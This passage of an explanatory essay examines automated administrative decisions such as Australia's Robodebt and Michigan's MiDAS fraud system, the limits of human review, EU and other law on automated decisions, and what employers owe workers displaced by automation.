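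The unlawful part was the rule, not the software. A clerk who followed the rule would have worked more slowly but broken the law just as often. In 2015 the department tried a manual version that also raised debts from the employer's total when people didn't respond, and those debts had the same defect. Australian law already allowed the department to use computer programs to make benefit decisions.

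### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had a different problem with its unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, which cost $47 million and decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. From late 2013 to mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and when the state reviewed some of them, 93% of the findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 93% refers to cases the computer had decided, according to the Associated Press (2017). Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that at least 20,000 of the people accused were innocent, and that a data-import fault often left the system without the information it needed.

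In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would seem to have hidden income. The system sent questionnaires, sometimes to online accounts that people no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment. These were allegations, which the court had to assume were true at that stage, but they fit the results of the state's review.

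Fraud also requires intent, which a program can't determine from two mismatched numbers. A person who misunderstands a form and is overpaid has to repay the excess but hasn't committed fraud. MiDAS therefore fails the technical tests that Robodebt can seem to pass, and a very small trial would have shown this. If 93% of the findings were wrong, an officer who properly investigated 20 chosen at random would have expected to find about 19 errors.

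FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a 2016 state audit found the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them. Years later, auditors found that the agency had programmed the software incorrectly and that the software set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. In December 2023 the agency was still planning to replace the system.

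### Would a person have done better?

The usual remedy after such cases is to put a person back in charge of each decision. One advantage is that a person can make exceptions, such as giving a debtor in hospital another month to pay.

There is some evidence that people use discretion this way. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received a score predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The score counted youth as a sign of risk, but the judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency and gave young offenders milder sentences than the score implied.

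But discretion also lets in arbitrariness and prejudice. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had an 88% chance of success with one judge and 5% with another in the same court. Such a gap is hard to describe as individual treatment. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. It estimated that following the algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without more crime. This was a simulation, and the judges may have cared about things it didn't measure, such as whether a defendant had children at home.

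A firm or agency can keep much of the leniency of human discretion, and avoid most of the arbitrariness, by letting staff waive a rule's requirements but never add to them. Sweden does something similar by leaving refusals of parental benefit to officers. Waivers still favour people who know they can ask for them.

People need to know the grounds for a decision to contest it. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt. Defenders of automation can fairly reply that this omission was the department's choice and not a limit of automation, because a written rule is easier to inspect than a clerk's reasoning. One sentence, such as "we divided your employer's total by 26", would have shown many people what was wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, provide a clear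 path to review and make their rules available to independent experts, but it didn't recommend banning such decisions.

The right to appeal a decision also has limits. Several members of Australia's administrative tribunal set aside debts because income averaging alone couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. An appeal protects the person who appeals, but when one rule produces hundreds of thousands of decisions, someone also needs the authority to stop its use.

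If an officer signs a decision, the person harmed by it knows who is answerable. But the officer may have had 30 seconds to decide and no authority to disagree. Michigan's completed review, which Robert Charette described in IEEE Spectrum in 2018, found that 85% of 40,195 fraud findings made by software alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure what the staff contributed, but their involvement clearly didn't make the findings reliable. The law scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. He argued that such policies can worsen matters by making a bad system look respectable. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this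 position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system that others designed.

It makes more sense to hold whoever approved the rule responsible. The commission referred some individuals for possible civil or criminal action, and the 2026 settlement followed claims of misfeasance, the deliberate or reckless abuse of public office. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million. Both settlements came many years after the automated decisions.

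Automating the easy cases also takes away beginners' practice. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students did 48% better on the practice problems, but when they later took an exam without it, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Experts may also lose skills. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they later performed without it. The study was not a controlled trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

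Keeping easy cases for beginners makes applicants wait, though, and waiting does harm. GAO reported in 2020 that about 48,000 Americans had gone bankrupt between 2014 and 2019 while awaiting a final decision on a disability benefit appeal, and that nearly 110,000 had died waiting between 2008 and 2019. Many were already seriously ill, so the delays didn't cause all of these bankruptcies and deaths, but a clerk's need for practice would be hard to defend as a reason to make applicants wait. Beginners can train on a sample of settled cases without delaying anyone, provided the organisation pays for the time.

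These arguments support review by a person who has the time, information and authority to change a result, especially when the result is a refusal or an accusation. They give very little support to review by someone who only clicks "Approve".

### What the law requires in 2026

The EU's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

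Matching a supplier company's invoice isn't a decision about a person, so Article 22 doesn't apply. Refusing a $20 refund is probably too minor to be covered. Automatically rejecting a job or loan application is clearly covered.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision, but a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in what the bank does. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

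The ruling makes it harder to escape the law by adding a nominal reviewer. An employer should assume that Article 22 applies if its software ranks applicants and its staff reject everyone below a certain score. How much independent thought a reviewer must contribute remains uncertain.

Article 22 might not have stopped Robodebt, because a government can pass a law authorising automated decisions. But the judges added that even an authorised system must follow the regulation's other principles, including the requirement that personal data be accurate. Income that a person never earned in a given fortnight would be hard to defend as accurate.

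The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a wider reform. A Council draft from early 2026 seems to have dropped them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing text applies until they finish.

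The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Suppliers must test and document these systems, build in logging, and design them so that a person can oversee them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties aren't yet in force, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

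| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law | August 2, 2028 |
| Already on the market or in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Intended for public authorities, even if already in use | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

The delay is partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

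Two limits of the Act matter for bounded tasks. A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date, and doesn't profile people. The Act also covers only AI systems, a term that isn't meant to include programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's division sum. Some of the worst documented harm from automated decisions came from software that a law on AI might not cover. That is a good reason to keep Article 22, which applies to any automated processing.

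Outside Europe, Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects their rights, and refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means. Australia has a much narrower rule from the Robodebt litigation. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* explains that the court declared debt decisions invalid, subject to certain conditions, if they relied solely on averaged tax data. The declaration settles the status of those debts but doesn't regulate later automated programs.

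### What employers owe the people who did the work

Automated decisions can wrong the people they concern. Automation can also harm the clerks who used to make the decisions, even if every customer is better off.

Many people think these workers deserve compensation or retraining. Everyone who uses the cheaper service gains a little, while a few workers lose a lot through no fault of their own. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were, years later, still earning about 25% less than expected. Those layoffs happened in the recession of the early 1980s, so an accounts clerk who loses a job in a healthy economy may well do better.

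Retraining has a mixed record. The United States offers it to workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants were earning less than similar workers four years later, partly because they had spent time in training instead of working. Some of the officials who approve applications are more lenient than others, so approval is partly a matter of luck. Benjamin Hyman (2018) used this variation to estimate the program's effect and found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years. His method better accounts for the possibility that the people who sign up already had worse prospects. Retraining can evidently work, but a firm shouldn't assume that offering a course is enough.

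A second view is that workers should have a say before the firm decides. German law partly provides for this. If a firm with more than 20 employees plans a major change, its works council, which the staff elect, can negotiate over the change and demand a "social plan" with payments for those who lose out. An arbitration board can impose the social plan if the two sides can't agree, but it can't forbid the change. Critics worry that such powers discourage investment. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) found no sign of this in German companies with workers on their boards, though a board seat differs from a works council's power over a particular project.

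Consultation can also prevent mistakes. Clerks know which exceptions the written rules leave out, as O2 learned when its scripts sent some customers several iPhones. The royal commission recommended that agencies genuinely consult front-line staff when designing new programmes. But clerks who expect to lose their jobs if they describe them accurately have little reason to help, so firms may have to promise something in return for honest answers.

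Others deny that automation creates any special duty to the workers it displaces. Workers also lose jobs because customers' tastes change or a rival opens across the street, and few people think the rival owes them compensation. If a firm had to pay whenever it automated an existing job, a new competitor that used software from the start would pay nothing and might drive the older firm out of business, costing its remaining staff their jobs. On this view, the state should support everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason.

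That argument is convincing when applied to the state. A person owes the same rent whether they lost their job to software or to a recession, and officials would struggle to establish which it was. The argument is weaker when applied to the employer, who may have encouraged the clerk to spend 15 years learning a system that no other firm uses, or asked the clerk to correct the outputs that made the replacement accurate enough. Advance notice, severance pay and a real chance at other work seem a fair return for that, even if a rival firm owes the clerk nothing.

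None of these positions does much for people who were never hired. If firms adjust mainly by hiring fewer beginners, as some of the employment evidence suggests, the people who lose out have no employer to compensate them and no works council to represent them. Only governments can help them, for instance by subsidising apprenticeships, and they would have to do so without knowing exactly who was affected.
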